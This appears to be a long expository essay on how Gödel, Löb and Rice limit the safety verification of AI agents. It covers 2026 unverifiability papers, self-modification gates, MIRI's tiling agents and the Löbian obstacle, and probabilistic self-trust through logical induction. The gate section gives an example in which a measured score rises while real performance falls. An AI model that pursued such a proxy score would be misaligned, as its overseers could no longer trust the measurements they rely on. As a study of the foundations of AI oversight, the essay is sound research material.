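Penrose concludes that no formal system captures human reasoning. Chalmers instead rejects the assumption in step 2, that I know I am sound. He considers a reasoner that can do Peano arithmetic, has beliefs that satisfy the three derivability conditions, and is certain of its own consistency. This reasoner contradicts itself, as Smullyan's type 4 reasoner does. The derivation does not assume that the reasoner is a machine, so a mind that no program could imitate would contradict itself too. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty.

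McCullough, whose discussions with Chalmers led to this argument, gives the example of ZFC with every true sentence of arithmetic added as an axiom. No program can list the axioms of this theory, but the theory still cannot prove its own consistency. This limit does not apply to the theory K from the previous section, because K cannot always prove that its theorems are theorems. By contrast, set theory can define arithmetical truth, so the enlarged ZFC can prove, for each of its axioms, that it is an axiom.

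Penrose (1996) replied that the contradiction disappears if we restrict which statements count as beliefs. He imagines an oracle that asserts every true statement of the form "this computation never halts" and nothing else. The oracle can privately believe that all its assertions are true, because the sentence that would cause the contradiction does not have the permitted form.

This is correct for the oracle, but the restriction does not help a reasoner that is a program. "This program never asserts the sentence G" means that a search through the program's assertions never finds G, so it has the permitted form. A sound program with enough arithmetic therefore cannot be certain of its own soundness. Penrose needs a reason to think that human mathematicians are entitled to this certainty, and the oracle does not provide one, because he stipulates that the oracle is always right.

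### Rice's theorem

Turing's result about halting extends to almost every question about what programs do. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if that property is semantic and non-trivial. A property is semantic if it depends only on the program's behaviour and not on how the program is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Prints the password on some input" meets both conditions. "Has fewer than 100 lines" is not semantic, and a program can check it easily.

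The password example shows how the proof works. For any program M, we can write a new program that ignores its input, runs M, and then prints the password. The new program prints the password exactly when M halts. An algorithm that could detect every password-printing program could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a corresponding result for their accurate and trusted systems. They construct a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A answers that the program has the property, the program then behaves like one that lacks it. Otherwise, it behaves like one that has it. The proof requires that A always return an answer and that running A not itself give the program the property.

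Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but it does not imply that any particular program is impossible to verify. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that ignores its input and prints 0 never prints the password. A method can also avoid wrongly approving any program if it is allowed to abstain. Programmers can make verification easier by choosing a simple design or a language in which every program halts.

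Some safe programs have no safety proof in a given theory. For example, PA cannot prove that the program that lists PA's theorems is safe. But Rice's theorem gives no reason to think that a particular AI system lacks such a proof. The theorem also does not cover questions that exhaustive search can settle in principle, such as those about a fixed neural network with finitely many possible inputs.

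### Recent claims that nobody can certify advanced AI

Several papers from 2026 apply these results to AI agents. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) models an agent as a fixed language model that sends programs to a computer and reads the results. One such agent runs a harmless program p on the user's input and, if p halts, runs a dangerous program q, so the agent is dangerous on exactly the inputs where p halts. For some choices of p, no algorithm can decide for every input whether the agent is dangerous.

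The proof assumes that the agent can request any program and that the computer has unlimited time and memory. If the context, the stored values and the running time are all limited, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete. It is then among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and all known methods can take exponentially long. The paper also finds that agents can be safe separately but unsafe together.

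These theorems are obstacles to a general safety checker, but the title claims more than they establish. For example, an agent that only ever requests one harmless addition program also fits the model, and its safety is easy to prove.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) assumes that a general AI can carry out any computation and modify itself without restriction. The paper accepts that exhaustive search can in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. It argues that it is still not enough to build only agents that are guaranteed to halt, as Melo and colleagues (2025) propose, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property holds in every finite environment. This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. But a developer needs a guarantee for only one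 design, and a single proof can cover that design in infinitely many environments.

The paper's main theorem is that if a fixed rule for self-modification makes at least one safe program unsafe, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule leaves that program's safety status unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita infers that lasting safety can be certified only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing.

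A simple example shows that this does not follow. In it, a program is safe if it always returns an even number, and the rule adds 2 to every output except 0, which it changes to 1. The rule meets the theorem's conditions because it makes the program that always returns 0 unsafe. But if the program starts by always returning 2, repeatedly applying the rule makes it always return 4, then 6, then 8. Its behaviour changes at every step, and a short induction proves that it remains safe forever.

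The paper also proves that a system can pass every test in a growing but always finite series and still be unsafe at each stage. This result applies to verifiers that only observe outputs on finitely many inputs, not to those that read the program's code or a proof about it.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines general intelligence relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a performance measure and a resource budget. Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can correctly certify general intelligence for all agents, and concludes that no agent with finite resources can certify itself. This conclusion is too strong, since a procedure that fails on some agents may still succeed on the one that runs it. The proof also has a gap, because Rice's theorem is about all programs, but Majumdar considers only agents that stay within the budget. If every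 agent must finish within a thousand steps and there are finitely many tasks, a program can test an agent by running it on each task.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses worst-case results to argue against a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use, but grants that particular restricted systems may be easy to verify.

### Deciding whether to accept a self-modification

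Developers of self-improving systems need a gate, a program that decides whether to accept each proposed change. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate that always returns a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. They score a program 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program scores 0, and a candidate to replace it runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The candidate is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it.

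Moser and colleagues note that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but they extend it. Letting the gate use randomness does not help, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time, because a program could simulate every sequence of coin flips and take the majority decision. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a human, since such a gate is not a program.

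A gate can meet both demands by running each candidate on a finite list under a fixed time limit and comparing their scores. A candidate that tries to run this gate inside itself exceeds the limit and scores 0.

The measured score can rise while real performance falls. In one example, a program solves 2k tasks correctly but too slowly to score on any. Each update makes the program fast enough to score on one more task but stops it from solving another. After k updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to k, but the number of tasks the program really solves has fallen from 2k to k.

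Gates that rely on statistical classification have a problem that does not come from undecidability. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies the case where safe and unsafe changes partly look alike to the classifier. A stricter classifier then accepts fewer unsafe changes but also fewer safe ones. If its error rate follows a standard type of schedule and falls fast enough to keep the total risk finite forever, the expected number of safe changes it accepts is also finite. In one calculation, a classifier allowed to accept an average of one in a million unsafe changes accepts only about 87 in a million safe ones.

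A gate that accepts a change only when it can prove the change safe avoids this trade-off. Scrivens tested one on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and it accepted 35.2% of the safe changes. The guarantee that it accepted no unsafe changes relied on estimates of how strongly parameter changes affect the model's behaviour, so it was not a complete proof.

Gates of this kind also reject some good changes, and better engineering cannot prevent this. Moser and colleagues show that a gate requiring a proof of improvement in a fixed sound system misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a change is an improvement requires proving that the current program scores 0, which may require proving that it never halts. A program can list everything that a fixed proof system proves, but no program can list all the true statements of this kind, so the system cannot prove them all.

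## Agents that act only on proofs, and why they cannot fully trust themselves

Suppose a system accepts a new version of itself only after proving that the new version will act well. The new version then has to do the same for its own successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. They found that the simplest design cannot approve a successor that reasons the same way it does.

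In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the draft, Yudkowsky explained why one would want proofs for self-modification. A system might change itself a billion times, and ordinary testing leaves each change with its own small chance of disaster. If that chance is one in a million, the system has about a 37% chance of surviving a million changes and practically none of surviving a billion. Proofs do not accumulate risk, because if the axioms are true, the billionth theorem is as reliable as the first. Yudkowsky limited the argument to changes inside a computer chip, where behaviour is nearly deterministic.

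The word "tiling" refers to a pattern that repeats. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that an agent's properties tile if the agent has no motive to change them over time.

### The Löbian obstacle

Let T be a theory that contains PA and can describe the agent's surroundings, and let G be the agent's goal, such as "nobody is ever harmed". The agent takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action achieves G. That is, it must prove b → G, where b stands for "the agent takes this action".

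Suppose this agent, the parent, considers building a successor that uses the same theory and rule. To approve it, the parent must prove that whatever the successor does will achieve G.

1. From the successor's code, the parent proves that the successor takes an action b only if T proves b → G. In symbols, b → □(b → G).
2. The parent supposes that the successor takes b, and infers □(b → G).
3. To conclude G, the parent needs b → G itself. It therefore needs the reflection principle □(b → G) → (b → G).
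4. The parent does not know which action the successor will choose, so it needs this principle for every action the successor might take.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves the principle for an action only if T already proves b → G for that action.

If T proved the principle for every action, it would also prove that every action achieves the goal. The agent's rule would then permit any action, including those that harm people. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

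The parent could avoid the reflection principle by proving b → G for each of the successor's options. But then it would have done the successor's thinking in advance, which defeats the purpose of building something smarter. MIRI's *New report*, which announced a 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, uses the term "Vingean reflection" for reasoning about a smarter successor. This reasoning has to be abstract, because a parent that could predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor.

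Löb's theorem limits the parent's use of proofs it has not seen. The parent can still use a finished proof, which it can check line by line. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives the example of a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine still cannot infer A. It has to retrieve the whole proof and check it, even though it can already infer that the proof will pass.

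### A tower that runs out

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the reflection principle for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, because T₅ contains the reflection principle for T₄, which step 3 requires. That successor can approve one that uses T₃, and so on. The chain ends with an agent that uses T₀, which cannot approve any successor by this method. Each generation also reasons in a weaker theory than its parent, which is the opposite of self-improvement.

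Starting the countdown at a higher level only delays its end. One can define a theory T_ω that contains all the finite levels, but an agent that uses it must still pick a particular finite level for its successor, perhaps the millionth, and the countdown begins from there. The same holds for levels indexed by larger ordinals, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked anonymous reviewers to assess MIRI's work, and one of them suggested that a large finite tower might be enough. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, agreed that finite towers help "in a sense". But MIRI wanted to know why the best available models of reasoning fail when applied to themselves, and adding more levels does not explain that. It did not intend to run agents of this kind. The reviewer's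 suggestion is still reasonable as engineering advice, since a tower of a trillion levels is easy to describe.

### Towers with no bottom

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can approve the next and no agent's theory falls below a chosen strength. Weaver calls these constructions clever but notes that they have "a nonstandard flavor".

One approach uses an infinite sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, ..., each of which proves that the next is consistent. The obvious version defines each Uₙ as PA plus the axiom "Uₙ₊₁ is consistent". All of these theories are inconsistent. Let D be the sentence "at least one of the theories is consistent". If D is true, then some Uₙ is consistent. This Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it proves D. Since Uₙ also contains PA, PA + D must be consistent. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA + D proves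 its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA + D is therefore inconsistent, so PA refutes D. But every Uₙ contains PA and proves D, so every Uₙ is inconsistent.

The weaker axiom "if n does not code a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1, then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent" avoids the contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the condition holds for every n, and Uₙ can verify it for its own n by a finite calculation, so each theory still proves that the next is consistent. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, since that would be a proof of Con(ZFC), so the argument against the obvious version no longer works.

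An agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can trust the successor's proofs of goals that are universal statements, such as "at every moment, the reactor is below its limit". If such a statement were false, a theory containing PA could verify a counterexample, so a consistent theory containing PA cannot prove it. This reasoning does not work for a goal such as "the message is eventually delivered". *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* notes this restriction for a system of descending theories it calls the consistency waterfall.

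The method called parametric polymorphism keeps a single theory and adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Its extra axioms state that if κ is above zero and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. The agent acts when it proves that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps, and its successor does the same one step later. Knowing that the successor has such a proof, the agent infers that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps after the handover. It adds its own step, which it has checked directly, and gets κ steps in all.

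This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the parent never infers φ(κ) from a proof of φ(κ). The theory is also sound, whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect. If they are true when κ is n, then everything the theory proves is true when κ is n, which is what the axioms require when κ is n + 1.

But the agent proves safety only for κ steps, not for all time, and its designers must divide the goal into single time steps. According to the same discussion, extending the method with ordinals allows goals such as "do this eventually, but choose the deadline later". Some goals remain hard to express even then.

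The procrastination paradox shows why goals with no deadline are a problem. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button, now or later. It reasons that if it does not press the button, its successor will act only on a proof that the button eventually gets pressed. If the agent trusts such proofs, it concludes that somebody will press the button and that it can safely leave the job to its successor. The successor and every later agent reason the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

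A comment on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares the paradox to an induction with no base case. Each agent's confidence depends on the next agent, and no agent has to press the button. If the chain must end, because the universe is finite or because the first agent built in a countdown, the last agent has to press it. A commenter on *Tiling Agents* asked when an agent's proof that an action achieves a goal implies that the goal really is achieved, and observed that the paradox shows this can't be guaranteed in general. Unlimited trust in its successors would therefore be a defect in an agent with open-ended goals, even if Löb's theorem allowed it.

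### What Weaver's systems verify

Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, began by changing the agent's rule for acting. If the agent may take an action after proving a sentence A, it may also take that action after proving □A. The agent can then act on its assistant's report. It can also act when it can show that a proof of A exists, even if the proof is too long to write out.

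This is not enough if the agent proves A ∨ □A without proving either half. The agent then cannot act, even though either half would permit the action. A similar problem arises if the action requires ∀n A(n) and the agent proves only that, for every n, T proves A(n). No consistent theory T containing PA can always infer the first from the second. As Heck's argument about Artemov's proposal showed, PA proves that for every n, T proves that n is not a proof of 0 = 1, so this inference would yield Con(T).

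Weaver therefore adds a new predicate, "assertible". A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular theory. The axioms include these:

- If A, then A is assertible. Weaver calls this capture.
- If A → B and A are both assertible, so is B.
- ∀n A(n) is assertible exactly when A(n) is assertible for every n.

Weaver leaves out the converse of capture, "if A is assertible, then A". Accepting this principle would mean accepting every justification at once, including those that use the principle itself. He also drops the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility.

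Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L held, it would be assertible by capture, which contradicts L. So the system proves ¬L. With the converse of capture, the system could then infer from ¬L that L is not assertible, which is L itself, and so contradict itself. Without the converse, the reasoning stops at ¬L.

The system also has an axiom stating that its other main axioms are assertible. It can then show, by going through a proof line by line, that every theorem it proves is assertible. It therefore also proves that its own consistency is assertible. If the agent may act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A, all the problem cases above disappear. For example, the system infers from A ∨ □A that A is assertible.

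When a system proves that its own consistency is assertible, it proves something much weaker than that it is consistent. Weaver observes that all the axioms about assertibility remain true if every sentence counts as assertible, including 0 = 1, so the system, if consistent, can never prove that 0 = 1 is not assertible. The system built from the false but consistent theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent and proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. An agent that used this system and followed Weaver's rule could justify any action.

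Weaver proves that this cannot happen if the starting arithmetical theory is sound. The system then never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Like the consistency proof for Willard's systems, this proof is given from outside the system.

Approving a successor that acts on its own is harder, because the parent must endorse every future judgment, not just one reported theorem. Weaver suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act, or limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. For a successor that does act, he introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each exactly 1 greater than the next. The first agent acts when it proves that the goal is "assertibly ... assertible", with κ₁ repetitions of the notion of assertibility. Its successor needs only κ₂ repetitions, because the parent's judgment that the successor's proofs are assertible adds the missing repetition.

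Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, so the constants have no definite values. The axioms about them are still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of them. This is again a countdown from an unspecified number. Weaver doubts that the problem, as usually posed, has a standard solution.

### Keeping the proof checker fixed

A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents*, a plainer guide to the draft, proposed a simpler approach. The parent only has to prove that its successor will never act without a T-proof of safety and will build the same restriction into its own successors. This claim is about the successor's code, so proving it does not require a reflection principle. The commenter acknowledged that the agents could then never improve their logic. The parent also no longer proves that the successor's actions will be safe. The developers have to trust T themselves,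 but they already had to when they built the first agent.

Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that programs able to modify themselves should attach a proof to each modification, as in the older Gödel machine design. It argues that progress in verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about tiling research, suggests fixing the top level of a learning algorithm while letting what it learns become very powerful. The commenter thinks the Löbian obstacle is important for systems that improve themselves without limit, but hopes that a fixed top level would make desirable properties easier to prove.

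### Whether the obstacle matters for learned systems

In the comments on Yudkowsky's announcement, Jonah Sinick argued that the model was too unlike any AI people would actually build. He expected the first general AI to consist of many interacting modules, like a human mind, and thought there might be ten billion equally plausible designs. He believed AI researchers would have to narrow the options by learning which designs failed, as bridge builders had done with materials, before they could do useful work on safety.

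Yudkowsky agreed that the model was unrealistic. He compared it to a program that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a program is far from practical, but he argued that people who could not describe it would be confused about chess. He also thought that mathematical ideas carry over between designs, so nobody has to guess the right design out of ten billion. The analogy is a fair reason to study simple cases, but it does not show that this case shares its main difficulty with practical systems. Yudkowsky said he could not be certain that it does.

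Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, objected that all learning is already self-modification, which ordinary learning algorithms do all the time. He also argued that methods other than logic can stop risks from accumulating. Let X measure how far a system is from disaster, on a scale from 1 to 0, where 0 is a disaster it cannot recover from. If no change lowers the expected value of X, a system that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of never reaching 0, however many changes it makes. Fallenstein replied that this restates the requirement without showing how to build a system that meets it. Steinhardt partly agreed but thought the restatement suggested better methods.

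Steinhardt pointed out that an AI can choose changes that existing tools can verify. Fallenstein answered that this works for the next version but not for the millionth, whose design the first version could not understand. The first version has to rely on a general argument that safe systems build only safe systems, and that argument needs the reflection principle. Fallenstein did not think ordinary human reasoning runs into the Löbian obstacle, but worried that it is too unreliable for a billion changes in a row.

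Open Philanthropy's reviewers raised similar doubts three years later. One thought the obstacle was probably not a problem for systems that judge their own reliability as people do, from experience and with probabilities. Another expected real agents to use logic when it helps but not to base all their reasoning on theorems. Soares agreed with much of this, noting that people more or less manage to trust themselves, and wrote that practical systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". MIRI used logic because it is the main mathematical tool for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". But he argued that if a system's rules of thumb approximate a method that fails, they will probably not work well either, and that "diagonalization isn't specific to logic-based systems".

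Yudkowsky had earlier argued that people never notice the problem in themselves because they would not understand their own source code even if they could read it. The obstacle is visible only in a system simple enough for somebody to state exactly what it will accept. On this view, an opaque reasoner may have the same difficulty without anyone being able to see it.

Soares is right that diagonal arguments apply outside logic, as Panigrahy and Sharan's program G shows, but G shows only that a system will fail on a case built to defeat it. The Löbian obstacle also requires an agent that acts only on proofs and a notion of proof that meets the derivability conditions. Nobody has shown that a trained network's judgments about itself meet those conditions. Löb's theorem would not prevent a network from approving its successor after a thousand tests, but the network would lack the guarantee Yudkowsky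 wanted, that errors do not build up over a very long series of changes. Demski and colleagues, following Stuart Armstrong, note that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they have begun to prove tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

Soares traced his remaining disagreement with the reviewers to two questions outside logic. He thought it would be very hard to make a smarter-than-human system safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He was also more hopeful than the reviewers that basic research could influence which kind of system people build first.

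### Testing soundness against the world

In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Morgan Rogers argues that the obstacle comes from asking for the wrong kind of assurance. No agent can justify its way of reasoning from first principles, and people reason anyway. Every agent that uses a logic must therefore believe, outside that logic, that its conclusions hold in the world. Rogers would keep this belief out of the axioms and have the agent test it by experience, changing its logic when the tests fail.

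One commenter objected that this only moves the problem. The original logic, L, combined with the belief that L is sound, forms a stronger system, L′. An agent that uses L′ can trust agents that use L, but not agents that use L′, including itself. The commenter also asked how the belief affects what the agent does, because if it changes nothing, the proofs in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft still apply.

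Rogers replied that both agents could hold the belief as long as each accepts only proofs in L from the other. The commenter thought this was the same obstacle, since the agents would endorse a weaker system than the one they use. Rogers agreed that this restates Löb's theorem but denied that it creates an obstacle.

Rogers's proposal works for an assistant that reports theorems of L, because the agent can act on the reports without seeing the proofs. It does not help with a chain of successors, because a successor that acts only on proofs in L cannot use the belief that L is sound to approve its own successor. The chain therefore ends after one step.

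The commenter also doubted that an agent can test its logic the way Rogers describes, because the logic includes claims about things nobody can check, such as facts about numbers that no program can compute. The revisable theory K, for example, has false theorems about programs halting that no test would expose.

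## Self-trust with probabilities instead of proofs

The agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft act only on proofs, and Löb's theorem prevents them from relying on proofs they have not seen. People rely on their own future judgment without a proof that it is sound, because they think it will probably be good. A mathematical reasoner with degrees of belief can similarly have considerable confidence in itself without contradiction, as long as its statements about its own probabilities are not perfectly precise.

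### A probability function that describes itself

At a week-long MIRI workshop, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried to get around Tarski's theorem by replacing truth with probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) reports their finding that a language can contain its own "subjective probability" function even though it cannot contain its own truth predicate.

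Let P assign a number to every sentence of a language that has a symbol for P itself. P must be coherent, which means that there is a way of weighting the models of a theory T so that P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. Theorems of T then have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0. But a coherent P can still be wrong about itself. For example, it might give φ probability 1 and also give probability 0 to the sentence stating that it does so. To rule this out, one could require, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

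a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

Here 'φ' is the code of φ. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a guide to the draft, explains why no coherent P meets this requirement. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to P('G') < 1. If P(G) is below 1, the requirement gives "P('G') < 1" probability 1, and since G is equivalent to that sentence, P(G) = 1, a contradiction. If P(G) = 1, "P('G') < 1" also has probability 1, so the other direction of the requirement puts P(G) below 1, which is again a contradiction.

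Christiano and his co-authors kept only one direction:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

Now let G be equivalent to P('G') < 0.8. If P(G) were above 0.8, P would give probability 1 to "P('G') > 0.8", which contradicts G, so P(G) would be 0. If P(G) were below 0.8, the same reasoning would make it 1. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.8, and that value leads to no contradiction. The scheme gives probability 1 to "P('G') lies between 0.79 and 0.81", and to the same statement with any narrower open interval around 0.8. It cannot give probability 1 to "P('G') = 0.8", because "P('G') < 0.8" is equivalent to G and so has probability 0.8.

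To prove that such a function exists, take any coherent P′ that gives T probability 1, and collect all the statements of the form "P('φ') lies between a and b" that are true when the symbol P is read as P′. Assign to P′ the set of coherent functions that give all these statements probability 1. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some P belongs to its own set, and this P satisfies the scheme.

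Yudkowsky noted in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the proof shows these probabilities should exist but not how to compute them. If T contains PA, no program can compute them. With such a program, one could go through all sentences in order, keep each sentence or its negation, whichever remained reasonably probable, and so compute a complete and consistent theory containing PA. Rosser's theorem shows that no such theory is computable.

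P also cannot give probability 1 to the general statement of its own reflection scheme, even though it is accurate about its own values to any desired precision. Under the weaker scheme, the sentence G that is equivalent to P('G') < 1 has P(G) = 1, so P gives probability 1 to the false statement "P('G') < 1". If P also gave probability 1 to the scheme and to its own coherence, it would give probability 1 to "P('G') = 1" as well, which is a contradiction.

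### Prices for unproved sentences

Ordinary probability theory cannot describe a reasoner who is unsure of a result because it has not finished the calculation. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is a 7, and the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) relaxes this requirement with an algorithm whose probabilities change from day to day and become coherent only in the limit.

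The algorithm learns from a deductive process, a program that publishes a growing list of theorems. For PA, the list Dₙ for day n could contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. On day n, the algorithm also sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so the price serves as the probability of φ.

Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. An efficient trader must compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, and its orders must depend continuously on the prices. For a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents", a trader that bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would leave the market with no stable price. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

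A trader's holdings on day n have one value for each assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit the market by buying one share a day. Its possible losses stop growing once the sentence is in Dₙ, and after that it gains 50 cents a day.

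A trader can also profit from sentences that never appear on the list. If a share of Con(PA) costs 20 cents and a share of ¬Con(PA) costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so together the shares are worth $10.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one for any deductive process as follows.

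1. List all efficient traders. To do this, pair every program with every polynomial time limit, and make no trade for a program on any day when it runs over its limit or produces an invalid order.
2. Give the traders budgets, and scale down any trade that could cost more than its trader has left. Otherwise one trader's losses could hide another's gains.
3. Combine the traders into a single large trader, with less weight on those later in the list and more of them included each day. If any efficient trader exploits the market, the combined trader does too.
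4. On day n, search for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever the truth values are.

Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The proof adjusts prices by raising the price of every sentence the combined trader buys and lowering the price of every sentence it sells, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the trader's strategy is continuous, this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain. A program can try all possibilities until it finds rational prices close enough to these to keep the combined trader's total gain below $1. The combined trader therefore does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

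### Confidence in the consistency of a theory

For a theory T and a number k, let Con(T, k) be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction in T has k or fewer symbols". If PA is consistent, then for every computable function f, the prices of a logical inductor over PA satisfy:

Pₙ(Con(PA, f(n))) → 1 as n increases

The function f may grow extremely fast. If f(n) is 2^(2^n), checking every proof of that length takes far longer than the computing time available to a trader on day n. But the resulting sentences are all theorems of PA, and writing them down takes little time. If their prices stayed too low, a trader could buy a share in each underpriced sentence, wait for the proofs to appear and make unlimited profits.

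The same holds for theories stronger than PA. If S is any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, then:

Pₙ(Con(S, f(n))) → 1 as n increases

If ZFC is consistent, an inductor that learns only from PA's theorems can therefore become confident that ZFC has no contradiction of length f(n) or less, even though PA cannot prove Con(ZFC).

The simpler rule of assuming that a theory is consistent until a contradiction turns up would also pass both of these tests. A logical inductor does better on inconsistent theories because it can assign a high probability to their inconsistency before anyone finds a contradiction. If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, then Pₙ("Sₙ is inconsistent") → 1, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

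The unrestricted sentence Con(PA) behaves differently. *Logical Induction* shows that the price of every sentence φ converges to a limit, P∞(φ), and that these limits are coherent. For an inductor over PA, assuming that PA's axioms are true:

0 < P∞(Con(PA)) < 1

The price of Con(PA) cannot converge to 0. If it did, a trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on one share when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. PA never refutes Con(PA), so on every day some permitted assignment makes each of these shares worth $1. The possible value of the trader's holdings would grow without limit, while its losses could never exceed $1. The price cannot converge to 1 either, because PA does not prove Con(PA) and a trader could use the same strategy on ¬Con(PA).

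The limiting prices spread probability over all the complete theories that contain PA. Some of these theories include ¬Con(PA), and PA's theorems provide no evidence against them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the limiting probability of Con(PA) is high, so that probability is not an estimate of how reliable PA is.

Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner should become certain of a true universal statement after seeing all its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that a logical inductor cannot do this. They cite a 2013 result that no computable process can approximate beliefs that meet Gaifman's demand, satisfy a weak form of coherence and avoid certainty about sentences that nobody can prove or refute. Jeroslow's theorem describes a similar conflict for systems that revise their axioms.

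A user who accepts Con(PA) can replace each probability Pₙ(φ) with the conditional probability of φ given Con(PA). The result is a logical inductor over PA + Con(PA). Its limiting probability for the consistency of PA + Con(PA) is again strictly between 0 and 1, so the user faces the same question about the stronger theory, as happens when one adds Con(T) to a theory T.

### Beliefs about present and future beliefs

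A logical inductor over PA can also assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. These become accurate to within a margin of error that shrinks to zero. If an efficient program lists the sentences φₙ, and Pₙ(φₙ) lies between a and b and is farther than that margin from both, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") approaches 1.

Self-referential sentences test this most severely. For a fixed rational p between 0 and 1, the diagonal lemma gives sentences χₙ with:

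PA ⊢ χₙ ↔ (Pₙ(χₙ) < p)

The price Pₙ(χₙ) converges to p. Suppose p is 0.8. A share in χₙ pays $1 if its price on day n is below 80 cents, so traders buy if the price is clearly lower and sell if it is clearly higher. The price settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it is on. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the price exactly and determine whether χₙ is true. The proportion of true sentences in the sequence keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%. This kind of calibration concerns long-run frequencies, so Panigrahy and Sharan's limit does not apply to it.

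The results about future beliefs come closest to the reflection principle □φ → φ. Let m be a day later than n that a program can compute from n in time polynomial in m, and let Eₙ be the expected value according to the prices on day n. Then, again for sentences φₙ that an efficient program can list:

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)) → 0

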